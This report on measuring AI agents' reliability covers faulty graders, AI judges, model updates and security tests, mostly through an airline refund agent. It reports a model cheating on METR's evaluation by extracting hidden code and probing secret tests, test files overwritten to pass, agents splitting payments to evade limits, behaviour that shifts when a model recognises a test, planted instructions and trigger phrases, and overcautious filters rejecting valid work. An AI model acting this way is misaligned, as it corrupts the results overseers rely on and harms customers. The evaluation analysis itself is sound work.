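### When the answer key is wrong

A failure rate also depends on the grader, the person, program or AI model that decides whether a run succeeded. τ-bench's grader is a program that compares the final database with an answer key. The errors that ruled out 24 of its 50 airline tasks included wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If the grader had rejected correct work on all 24, a perfect agent would have scored 52%.

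Rabanser and colleagues compared their results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 without faults. Every agent's success rate was significantly higher on the 26. Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate, also improved markedly. Consistency and robustness improved for some agents, but not reliably.

Suppose an agent solves a task correctly on all five runs and is 95% confident each time. If the answer key is wrong, all five runs count as failures, and the agent's calibration score suffers because it appears extremely overconfident. Its outcome consistency doesn't change, because five failures score the same as five successes. A checker with a bad answer key can therefore measure an agent's consistency fairly well while getting its failure rate badly wrong. The comparison is imperfect, however, because removing 24 tasks also changed the mix of tasks.

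### How often are the checkers wrong?

τ-bench isn't unusual. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which asks two main questions about a test. One is whether an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability in question (task validity). The other is whether a pass really means that the agent completed the task (outcome validity). They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven with flaws in task validity, seven with flaws in outcome validity, and shortcomings in how all ten reported their results.

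Some of the flaws were large. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing passes 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The do-nothing agent passes because leaving the database unchanged is the right result whenever the agent should refuse. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the test files, even though they were in a password-protected archive. Errors can also count against the agent. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

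Any third party can easily check a test by running a do-nothing agent on it. If a refund test gives a good score to an agent that refuses everyone, or to one that pays everyone, the score is weak evidence of good judgement.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong (plausible range 10% to 22%). In about two thirds of the wrong verdicts, the checker had rejected a valid solution. In the rest, the task was impossible, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. The error rate ranged from zero on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others. The audit didn't cover runs marked as successes, so it can't show whether the benchmarks were too harsh overall.

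A test that is good enough to rank mediocre agents may be useless for certifying an excellent one, because as agents improve, a larger share of their recorded failures are correct solutions that were wrongly rejected. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct solutions. If an agent truly fails on 40% of tasks, its measured failure rate is 43%, and only 7% of the failure verdicts are wrong. If it truly fails on 1%, its measured failure rate is about 6%, and five out of six failure verdicts are wrong.

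Checkers can also be too lenient or inconsistent. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the reference solution still gets full marks from the official checks after one of its changes is removed. On MCP-Atlas, the AI judge's verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks when it was run again on identical input.

Testers don't always notice such errors, because a faulty checker and a faulty agent produce the same result. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on reviving old software with coding agents, describes 28 defects in its own checkers, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

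Auditing a test is getting cheaper. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, checker and software environment. The comparison revealed 12 defects in a scientific benchmark that nine subject-matter experts had helped review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the reference solution used a different data file from the one named in the instructions. Auditing 50 tasks cost less than $15, although an expert still has to confirm the findings. A certifier who charges thousands of dollars can reasonably be expected to do such an audit.

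### Can an AI model grade the runs?

An answer key exists only where somebody has written one. A company that wants to monitor thousands of real conversations usually has an AI model read them and decide which went well. Im tested how well this works by grading the same 2,160 conversations in several ways. The graders reported very different failure rates:

| Grader | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| AI judge reading the transcript | 4% |
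| Program comparing the database with the answer key | 47% |
| Human graders, estimated from 120 conversations | 43% |

The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but that verdict was mostly "pass". Two people confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and the judge passed all 11. A conversation in which the agent politely cancels a ticket it shouldn't cancel reads like good service. Giving the judge the company's policy made no difference.

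The judge in the main experiment was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. The strongest model I tried still passed six of the 11. Given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the people had judged correct. A simple rule did better at this one job. It caught all 11 by failing any conversation in which the database changed when the task called for no change. The rule works only if somebody has specified in advance which requests should lead to a change, and it doesn't check whether the agent refunded the right amount.

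Other studies found much better AI judges. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges with written notes on what each task required agreed closely with a human grader, scoring 0.84 to 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *ShellBench* (2026) gave its judge narrow yes-or-no criteria, and the judge matched the human consensus on 89.9% of decisions, though it passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the humans had marked as failed. These results suggest that what the judge is asked matters as much as which model does the judging. For example, "Did the agent refund $180 to the original card?" is easier to grade than "Did the agent handle this request correctly?"

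AI judges can also be too strict. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared an AI judge with scripted checkers on web tasks, and a person reviewed a sample of the runs. The person agreed with 34 of the 36 passes given only by the judge, and with 19 of the 24 given only by the scripts. In these disagreements, both graders erred mostly by failing runs that should have passed. A third party therefore can't assume it knows which way a judge errs, and has to measure the judge's errors on the test in question.

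People aren't perfect graders either. The two graders, Im and a colleague, initially agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in only 65% of conversations. After meeting to align their criteria, they agreed in 74%. If two careful readers of a policy disagree about a quarter of cases, a 1% failure rate for breaking that policy doesn't mean much until the airline writes clearer rules.

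An AI judge can also spot a problem that nobody acts on. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automated check flagged no conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring sheet had no category for a mishandled order, so it filed nearly all of these under "brand voice", and the check that could block a release did not use its scores. An auditor who finds "AI review of every conversation" among a vendor's controls should ask what happens when the AI reports a problem.

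### Can the tester correct for a bad grader?

If a tester knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the result. Let s be the agent's true success rate, a the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and b the share of failed runs that it passes. The reported success rate is

q = a·s + b·(1 − s), so s = (q − b) / (a − b).

If a judge passes 95% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will appear to succeed 82% of the time. Applying the formula to the 82% recovers the true rate of 80%.

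The correction works only if the grader can tell success from failure. Im's figures imply that the judge passed about 97% of the conversations that people considered correct and 92% of those they considered wrong. The correction divides by the difference between these two rates, which is only four or five percentage points, so it magnifies any error in q more than twenty times.

Another problem is that a and b depend on the agent. Suppose the supplier releases a new version that also succeeds 80% of the time, but its mistakes look more convincing, so the judge passes 50% of them. The reported success rate rises to 86%. If the tester corrects this with the old version's error rates, it gets

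(0.86 − 0.30) / 0.65 ≈ 86.2%.

The tester would therefore report a six-point improvement when there was none. Without correction, the apparent improvement would have been four points, so the correction made the comparison worse.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found in public results from coding agents that more capable agents were more likely to get a failed solution past the judge. Reusing the judge's error rates from an older version of an agent raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. In a separate test on τ-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalized a procedural habit that the database check did not measure.

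Li recommends having a more trustworthy grader check a sample of current results from both versions on the same tasks. The AI judge saves little of this work, since adding its verdicts to 80 checked tasks narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%. Li checked the judge against whether the code passed its tests, which is also an imperfect measure, and human review of the solutions was still pending.

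### Eleven hours, 71 or more than 270?

Sometimes everyone agrees about what the agent did and the result still depends on what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that it completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

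| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts these runs as failures. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

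The best way to score cheating depends on what the result is for. A company that wants work done should count it as failure, because a program that passes its tests by copying the answers won't do the company's work. That rule is more questionable for someone who wants to know what the model is capable of, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Under any scoring rule, METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects.

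The same issue arises if the refund agent pays a passenger $600 in three parts to get around its $200 limit. A grader that compares the amount paid with the amount owed will record a success, but one that checks whether the agent stayed within its authority will record a failure. The airline should decide which grader to use before the test, and the report should give the number of such cases separately so that a reader who disagrees can recalculate the score.

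The supplier can also influence what readers learn. OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information and changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The software and the person around the model

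METR also believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A score therefore always reflects the test setup as well as the model. Rabanser and colleagues warn that different supporting software could produce a quite different reliability profile. Pan and colleagues conclude that a reliability claim needs results from the exact configuration the buyer will deploy.

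Adding a safeguard changes the configuration too, and it doesn't always help. Im put up to three safeguards around the agents. An AI model checked each database change before it happened, asked the agent to revise a doubtful one and, if that didn't work, ended the conversation and handed the case to a person. None of the combinations significantly reduced forbidden changes. It appears, from the records, that the checking model rejected valid requests because its summary left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. An auditor who confirmed only that the safeguard existed would have missed this problem.

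Comparing two configurations also takes repeated runs. Im first compared the standard agent with the same agent inside the new software, with every safeguard switched off. Both succeeded on 36% of the 50 airline tasks, but each succeeded on seven tasks that the other failed. Anyone who looked only at individual tasks could have wrongly credited the new software with seven improvements, even though its safeguards were off.

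A human reviewer changes the object of measurement even more. Let f be the agent's failure rate, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The failure rate of the agent and reviewer together is

f·(1 − c) + (1 − f)·w.

At the travel agency, f is 10.5%. If the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes and spoils 1% of the correct decisions, the combined rate is 3.0%. If the reviewer gets used to clicking "approve" and catches only 30%, the combined rate rises to 8.2%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 3.0% from a trial with an attentive reviewer, but a buyer who later removed the reviewer to save money would be back at 10.5%.

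How many mistakes a reviewer can catch also depends on which decisions the reviewer sees. Companies often require approval only for payments. A wrongly refused refund involves no payment, so the reviewer never sees it. If half of the agent's mistakes are wrongful refusals, at least 5.25% of the agency's requests will go wrong no matter how careful the reviewer is.

In their submission to CAISI, the Princeton University researchers call the human reviewer a "reliability backstop" but add that far too little has been done to measure how well people and agents work together on multi-step tasks. A third party can measure how often the reviewer catches mistakes by slipping known ones into the reviewer's normal queue, ideally after the reviewer has been on the job for a few months. It should report the agent's own failure rate alongside the combined one, so that a buyer with a different reviewer,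 or none, can use the result.

### Why not use the buyer's own cases?

Much of this trouble comes from using tests built for other settings. The airline could instead draw tasks from its own past requests, define success by its own fare rules and test the configuration it plans to use. Official guidance is moving in this direction. In a NIST draft described by Pan and colleagues, evaluators state their objectives, build tests for the specific context, take measurements and then question the evidence.

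The airline should sample simple and disputed requests separately rather than draw all 300 at random. A random sample would include only about 15 disputed requests, too few to estimate the failure rate reliably for the kind that causes the most trouble. The airline could test 150 of each kind and weight the results by their shares of its traffic. With the failure rates above, the overall figure would be as precise as one from a random sample, and the margin of error for disputed requests would be about a third as large. Another buyer could also reweight the separate rates to match its own traffic.

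Past cases make an imperfect answer key because the employees who decided them made mistakes, so two people should independently review at least the disputed ones. The outcomes may also be in the records that the agent can search, a kind of leak that Dong and colleagues warn of in company settings. For example, an agent could look up a booking, find that the airline has already paid the refund, and give the right answer without understanding the fare rules.

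The main drawback of testing agents on different tasks is that their scores are hard to compare. Suppose the airline reports a 2% failure rate for the first agent, and the agency reports 7% for the rival. A third company that handles mostly disputes would naturally choose the first agent, although the rival is better at them. Public benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every agent the same tasks, but those tasks may not resemble any company's actual work, and agents can look up the answers once they are online.

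A third party that tests agents for many buyers could make its results partly comparable by defining "simple" and "disputed" the same way for every buyer and adding a small set of common tasks to each buyer's own. It would have to keep the common tasks secret from the suppliers, who often pay for the test.

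## How long does a test result stay true?

Suppose the airline tests its refund agent in February 2026, using its own past requests and the exact configuration it plans to deploy, and finds a failure rate of 2%. By November that figure may be wrong, even though the test was sound, because somebody has changed the agent, its environment has changed, or the test no longer resembles the agent's ordinary work.

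### When somebody changes the agent

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists changes that should make a financial institution reassess an agent. The list fits an airline just as well:

| AIUC's trigger: a change in | Example at the airline |
|---|---|
| Model, version, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The supplier moves the agent to a newer model |
| Prompts, policies, routing, reference sources or guardrails | The airline rewrites its page of fare rules |
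| Data sources, rights, sensitivity or the mix of live data | A partner airline's bookings enter the database |
| Tools, connected systems, ability to run code or contact outsiders | The agent can now email hotels |
| Identities, permissions, transaction limits or approval thresholds | The refund limit rises from $200 to $2,000 |
| Memory, autonomy, planning, delegation or work with other agents | The agent starts to remember earlier complaints |
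| Monitoring, logs, incident handling or human oversight | The employee who reviewed large refunds leaves |
| Hosting, environment, supply chain or a critical outside company | The supplier changes its cloud provider |
| Scale, geography, customers, business line or purpose | The airline starts selling to tour groups |
| Threats, incidents, near misses, falling performance or new capabilities | Thieves find a phrase that wins refunds |

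AIUC calls a change material if it could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the limits the company approved for the agent, or the conclusion of an earlier assessment. It generally prefers to retest only the affected parts, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This works for changing a refund limit, because a checker can read the new rule and try a few amounts, but it works badly for replacing the model, which is used in every decision.

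A vendor can change its agent's underlying model more than once before an annual certificate expires. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. A vendor that passed its audit with Opus 4.6 in February could have moved to Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5 before the certificate was eight months old. AIUC-1 requires vendors to test internally before making any change that needs formal approval, but each vendor documents which changes those are. Outside tests happen on a fixed schedule rather than when the model changes. Opus 5 was the newest Opus model for only about two months, so a vendor that always used the newest one and had outside tests every three months had roughly a one in three chance of never undergoing an outside test with Opus 5.

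### Is the new version better?

An upgrade can raise the average and still break things that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study "negative flips", answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

P(new version wrong | old version right).

One study compared successive versions of small models that anyone can download. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems included. After each update, the new version failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old one had solved, or at least 8% of the old version's successes. These models weren't agents, and each had only one attempt per problem, so some of these failures may be bad luck on a borderline problem rather than a lost ability.

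Suppose an update cuts the refund agent's failure rate from 5% to 4%, with a negative flip rate of 2%. Out of 100,000 requests, the new version corrects 2,900 of the old version's 5,000 mistakes but makes 1,900 new ones. The airline can't find all the new mistakes by rechecking only the requests on which the old version had low confidence, because Sheng and Lu found that low confidence only partly explained the flips. They also found that no warning sign worked best for every kind of task and every update.

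Asking the new version whether it follows the rules doesn't help either. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same persona, memory and rules, and tested their compliance in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields. Only some model swaps changed the agent's decisions significantly, but every model claimed full compliance. The shared instructions greatly improved compliance in one model but had a negligible effect on the other two, so a prompt that works well with today's model may do little for its replacement.

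Among the largest commercial models, too, Rabanser and colleagues found that even the latest didn't reliably improve in outcome consistency on both benchmarks. The Princeton University submission to CAISI says that "newer is not always more reliable" and warns that companies that upgrade based on accuracy alone may introduce new reliability problems.

A change in format can do as much damage as a wrong answer if another program has to read the output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check of several Claude models on coding tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, but the output for tasks involving structured data changed more. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python.

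A buyer can measure how much an update changes an agent's decisions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift as

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)),

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to an employee. A high D isn't necessarily bad, because the new version may be correcting old mistakes, but it identifies the requests that somebody should inspect. A low D isn't necessarily reassuring. If the old version refunded $180 and the new one refunds $120, both chose to pay, so the difference doesn't count.

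An inconsistent agent's decisions also differ between runs of the same version. If it grants a request 60% of the time, two runs will differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases. The airline should therefore run the old version twice and use the rate at which those runs differ as a baseline.

### Same agent, different surroundings

An agent can get worse without anyone changing it. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a flight database that lists the departure time first on Monday and, after an update, the airline first on Tuesday. An agent that relies on field order would then read the wrong field. Most agents coped well with the few changes of this kind in the Princeton tests.

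New kinds of request are harder to prepare for. Suppose a new law entitles passengers to compensation for long delays. Soon 5% of all requests concern the law, and the agent fails on 40% of those. Its overall failure rate rises from 2% to

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%.

The February test result is still correct for every kind of request that the test covered. The answer key can also go out of date. If the airline changes its fare rules, an agent that still applies the old rules will score well on the old test.

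Security results go out of date because attackers keep looking for weaknesses the testers missed. The peculiar phrase that always makes the agent pay hardly affected the failure rate while it was rare. If someone posts it on a travel forum and it starts appearing in one message in 200, it adds half a percentage point to that rate, even though the agent hasn't changed. A weakness that only a thief would have cared about now causes failures in ordinary use.

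### When the test stops resembling the work

Suppliers can make a test result misleading without meaning to. Suppose a supplier writes 20 versions of its prompt, tests each on the same 300 requests and keeps the best. If every version has a true failure rate of 5%, and their results are independent, the version it keeps will fail on about 2.8% of those requests on average, but on about 5% of new ones.

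Suppliers could also game the tests deliberately, which Rabanser and colleagues warn could create a false sense of security. For example, a supplier could store the agent's first answer to each request and repeat it whenever the identical request comes in. Outcome consistency would rise to a perfect 1, but the agent would be no better at judging refunds, and a passenger who changed one word might still get a different answer.

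Outsiders can't easily tell whether suppliers already aim at particular scores. The Princeton researchers suspect that companies train for calibration and safety, because these have improved more than consistency and discrimination, but they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private. Training for a metric is fine if the improvement carries over to real work, for example if an agent's confidence ratings become more accurate for passengers as well as testers.

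A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is indirect evidence that a model can respond to the test as well as to the task, but it doesn't show how much more or less often the model would fail in ordinary work.

Such a difference would bias the result in a way that more runs can't fix. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, f₁ its failure rate in those runs and f₀ its failure rate otherwise. The tester will measure

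r·f₁ + (1 − r)·f₀.

If the model recognises half of the runs as tests, and fails on 1% of those and 5% of the rest, the measured failure rate is 3%, however many runs the tester adds, but passengers would experience 5%. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model fails more often on runs it recognises as tests because nothing is at stake in them.

### Can a buyer freeze the model?

The simplest defence against unwanted updates is to pin the model, which means requesting a fixed version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains that "gpt-4o" is a label the provider can move to newer versions, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" should always refer to the same one. A model's behaviour can change greatly under a label that moves. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such label, two months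 apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Pinning a model version depends on the provider keeping its promise not to change it. Providers may still change their hardware or serving software, or quietly run a compressed version of the model to save money. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an experiment on a pinned GPT-4o version produced a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but the June result was exactly zero in all eight runs, which a fault in the experiment's software could also explain. *Test Before You Deploy* also reports a suspected silent change, because a function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but ordinary variation between runs could explain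 that.

Better evidence comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent a very short prompt to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). They recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words, or parts of words, of its reply, and looked for shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, which many companies host.

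This kind of monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrates a method on 131 endpoints that needs only the model's ordinary answers. Neither method shows whether a change made the agent better or worse at handling refunds. A third party could use either one to detect when a proper test is needed, if the supplier lets it query the same endpoint the agent uses.

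Pinning also works only until the provider retires the model version. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, says this happens within 12 to 18 months of release. If an agent's model is already nine months old at the audit, the provider could retire it three months later, with most of the certificate's year left. The guide adds that one request often passes through several models, for example to check it for safety, classify it and write the answer, and that the company must revalidate each step when its model changes. A pinned agent also keeps its known weaknesses, and pinning doesn't protect it against new attacks or keep it compliant with new laws.

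### What quarterly tests catch

Tests every three months can reveal a lasting decline, whatever its cause, but not quickly. A decline that starts at a random moment will last a month and a half, on average, before the next test. If the agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day for the airline and its failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, it will make about 1,800 extra mistakes in that time.

The test must also be large enough to detect the decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the airline needs about 1,100 new requests for each of the two tests. If both tests use the same requests, it needs fewer, because differences in difficulty cancel out. About 590 are enough if the agent's answers go from right to wrong on 2.5% of requests and from wrong to right on 0.5%. But a fixed set gradually becomes outdated, and suppliers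 can tune their agents to it. *RADE* sensibly recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one.

AIUC-1's quarterly tests could entirely miss a rise in wrongly refused refunds, because they aren't required to check for these refusals. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions the audit covered, since a vague description such as "the agent" usually means the certificate doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

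*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes testing when something changes rather than on a fixed schedule. It points out that the buyer's usual approval process won't catch a provider's new release, because the buyer didn't make the change. Its rules require the buyer to suspend the affected agent at once and reinstate it only after it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for agents in the framework's Tiers 1 and 2. This is safe but expensive for an airline that would have to process 2,000 refunds a day by hand while its agent is suspended. Keeping the old version running while testing the new one is cheaper, but the provider must offer both versions for a while and announce the switch in advance.

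### Hidden and generated test sets

Hidden tests catch memorised answers and overfitted prompts, because a supplier can't tune its agent to requests it has never seen and the agent can't look up unpublished answers. However, the agent usually runs on the supplier's servers, so the supplier receives each hidden request the first time a tester uses it. A third party needs the supplier to agree by contract not to keep or train on those requests, and should replace them regularly anyway. If it replaces 300 requests each quarter, writing the new answers takes 25 hours at five minutes per answer.

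Generated tests take less work to renew. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that let testers rename data fields, reorder responses or make tools fail with a chosen probability. For the airline, a program could vary the fare, the cancellation time and the number of unused flights, and calculate the correct refund from the fare rules. But it can calculate the answer only when the rules are clear, and the agent fails mostly on disputed requests. The program also produces only the kinds of variation its designer thought of, and a supplier that learns the pattern can train its agent on thousands of similar examples. A model that can detect the style of a test may also detect it in a hidden or generated request.

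### Why production logs lack a verdict

The airline could instead check a sample of the agent's real decisions. The sample would reflect the effects of new laws, new attacks and unannounced updates, and the agent would have no test to recognise. AIUC wants companies to keep records of inputs and outputs, the material the agent retrieved, each tool call and its result, the permissions used, human approvals and the consequences. It prefers these records to the model's account of its reasoning.

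Even a perfect record of this kind contains only what the agent did. A program can search it for rule violations, such as a refund over $200 issued without approval, but no fixed rule can determine in every case whether the airline owed the refund.

Complaints seldom show whether a refund decision was correct. Passengers don't report most overpayments, some give up after a wrong refusal without complaining, and others complain about correct refusals. The log may also lack the decisive evidence, for example if an employee promised the refund by phone.

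So people have to review a random sample. If they find six mistakes in 300 decisions, the failure rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. That range is too wide for them to notice if the rate doubles from one month to the next. The Princeton researchers suggest looking for early warnings, such as changes in how often the agent uses its tools, but they present this as a subject for research. A sudden rise in the share of refunds granted would be worth investigating, although the cause might just be a storm that grounded the airline's planes.

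Sampling requires more of the supplier than most tests do. The supplier must keep complete logs, protect passengers' personal data and let the third party choose the cases, because a supplier that picks its own sample can leave out the embarrassing ones. Even then, the sample will usually miss rare disasters. A monthly sample of 300 out of 60,000 decisions has a 0.5% chance of including any particular decision.

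### Incident reports, as in aviation

Incident reports are meant to deal with rare disasters. The Princeton researchers want a counterpart to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous, structured reports and which they say has produced enormous safety gains. Each report on an agent would identify the kind of failure, such as inconsistency or misplaced confidence, so that other companies could learn from it. AIUC proposes recording the source of the failure, the harm, how long detection took, the configuration and its providers, the control that limited the loss, and how the failure was corrected. If several airlines used the same model, one airline's report could prompt the others to retest.

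Reports can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many decisions went right or how many failures went unreported. A rise in reports may mean that agents are getting worse or companies more honest. Suppliers would also have to disclose mistakes that customers and lawyers could use against them, so AIUC asks for safeguards for confidential and legally privileged information.

Aviation also has the advantage that a pilot who nearly collides with another plane usually knows it and can report it, whereas an agent working unattended may have no witness. Controls can partly make up for this. AIUC counts an event as a near miss if a working control kept it from becoming an incident, so every time the payment tool blocks a $600 refund, the airline has a near miss on record. It can divide the number of near misses by the number of refund requests and track the rate weekly, but it still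 won't learn about wrong refunds within the limit.

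## Can security test results be turned into a reliability score?

A company that has paid for a security test might hope to get a reliability score from it. The tester has already built a copy of the agent's environment, run the agent thousands of times and recorded what it did. Reusing that work would cost much less than measuring reliability from scratch.

### The case for conversion

Both kinds of test need a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a mistaken payment moves no real money. They also need logs of every tool call, a written list of what the agent is allowed to do, and enough repeated trials to distinguish recurring behavior from chance.

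Some of the results also overlap. When a security tester checks whether the refund agent can exceed its authority, the log records every payment the agent attempts without permission. Such a payment is a failure whether a thief provoked it or the agent misread the fare rules. Reliability testers also check some security behavior. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their definition of reliability, but one of the four rules they checked on the airline tasks required the agent to resist attempts to get around the airline's policy.

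The five Princeton University researchers who wrote to CAISI want its guidelines to include reliability tests alongside adversarial ones, as part of one programme. They say testers could already standardise the methods, including repeated runs and checks for broken rules.

This is a good argument for sharing a laboratory. A tester could reuse quite a lot:

| Already in the security test | Use in a reliability test | What the tester must add |
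|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with working tools | Ordinary requests can run without real consequences | Realistic bookings and occasional tool faults |
| Logs of tool calls | Comparing the agent's steps from run to run | A verdict on whether each decision was right |
| List of permitted actions and limits | Finding unauthorised actions in ordinary runs | The fare rules, to find wrong refusals |
| Software for repeating runs | Measuring consistency | Honest requests, with several runs of each |
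| Attack scenarios | Control runs with the attack removed | Weights that match the buyer's traffic |

The control runs probably yield the most information for the effort they take. Many attack scenarios are ordinary tasks with something malicious hidden in the material, so the tester can delete the malicious part, rerun the task and see whether the agent does its job.

Security test results for fixed rules also count as evidence of reliability, without any extra runs. The payment tool's $200 limit, for example, applies to thieves and honest passengers alike, so a security tester who has verified it has also verified that the agent can't accidentally pay $600 in one go. This works only for fixed rules, and the Princeton researchers propose measuring the rest of an agent's reliability rather than inferring it from attacks.

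### What 5,835 tests could prove

ElevenLabs' AIUC-1 certificate is a convenient case for trying to convert test results directly into a reliability score, because the company has published the exact number of tests. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written for ElevenLabs, Limebear reports 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories and describes the process as adversarial simulation. He says AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category, but he doesn't give ElevenLabs' rates.

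Suppose, for illustration, that the agents failed none of the 5,835 tests and that the tests were independent. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. That bound could be misread as a reliability score of 99.95%.

That bound would apply to further tests drawn in the same way from the same collection of simulations. Even for security, it depends on assumptions that may not hold. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417 of them, and the bound for each category would rise to 0.7%. If the tests were variations on 100 basic attacks, and all the variations on an attack succeeded or failed together, they would count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound would be 3%. The bound also may not hold for real attackers, because they don't pick attacks at random from the tester's collection.

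For reliability the problem is worse, because hardly any customers are attackers. Let s be the share of messages that are attacks, v the share of attacks that succeed and h the share of honest requests that the agent gets wrong. Then

overall failure rate = s·v + (1 − s)·h.

If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a bound of 0.05% on v limits the first term to 0.00005 percentage points. The test doesn't limit h, so from this result alone, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 99.9%. Testing more attacks wouldn't narrow that range.

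### Two refund agents that break the formula

Suppose the airline's developers worry about commands hidden in attachments, so they train the refund agent to reject any claim whose attachment contains an instruction. The agent now resists every such attack, which gives it a perfect security record. But it also wrongly rejects one in five valid claims, because they include a letter in which a hotel or the airline's own gate staff has written "please refund this passenger".

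An agent that always pays when it sees one peculiar phrase could still handle 3,000 ordinary requests without a mistake. That result would support a claim of 99.9% reliability, but the agent would pay the first thief who used the phrase.

Such agents show that no formula can work in every case, but they don't rule out a statistical link. If careful developers tended to build agents that are both secure and reliable, a good security result would be a reason to expect good work on ordinary tasks. Several benchmarks collect the data needed to start testing whether they do.

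### What happens to ordinary work when security improves?

The best known of these benchmarks is AgentDojo, which gives agents office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants malicious instructions in the material they read. *SecOPD* (2026) describes AgentDojo's three measures: how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it completes the attacker's task. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, for example by paying the right bill and also sending money to the attacker.

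These measures cover only part of reliability, since a completion rate from single attempts doesn't show whether the agent would get the same result if it repeated a task. They do show whether defences make the agent better or worse at ordinary work.

Some defences make agents worse at ordinary tasks. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector of malicious text raised so many false alarms that GPT-4o's completion of ordinary tasks fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with a filter called PIGuard. The filter cut the success rate of a standard attack to 0.0%, but completion of ordinary tasks dropped from 89.5% to 54.4%, which means the agent failed at them more than four times as often. Attacks generated by AutoDojo itself still succeeded 8.2% of the time despite the filter.

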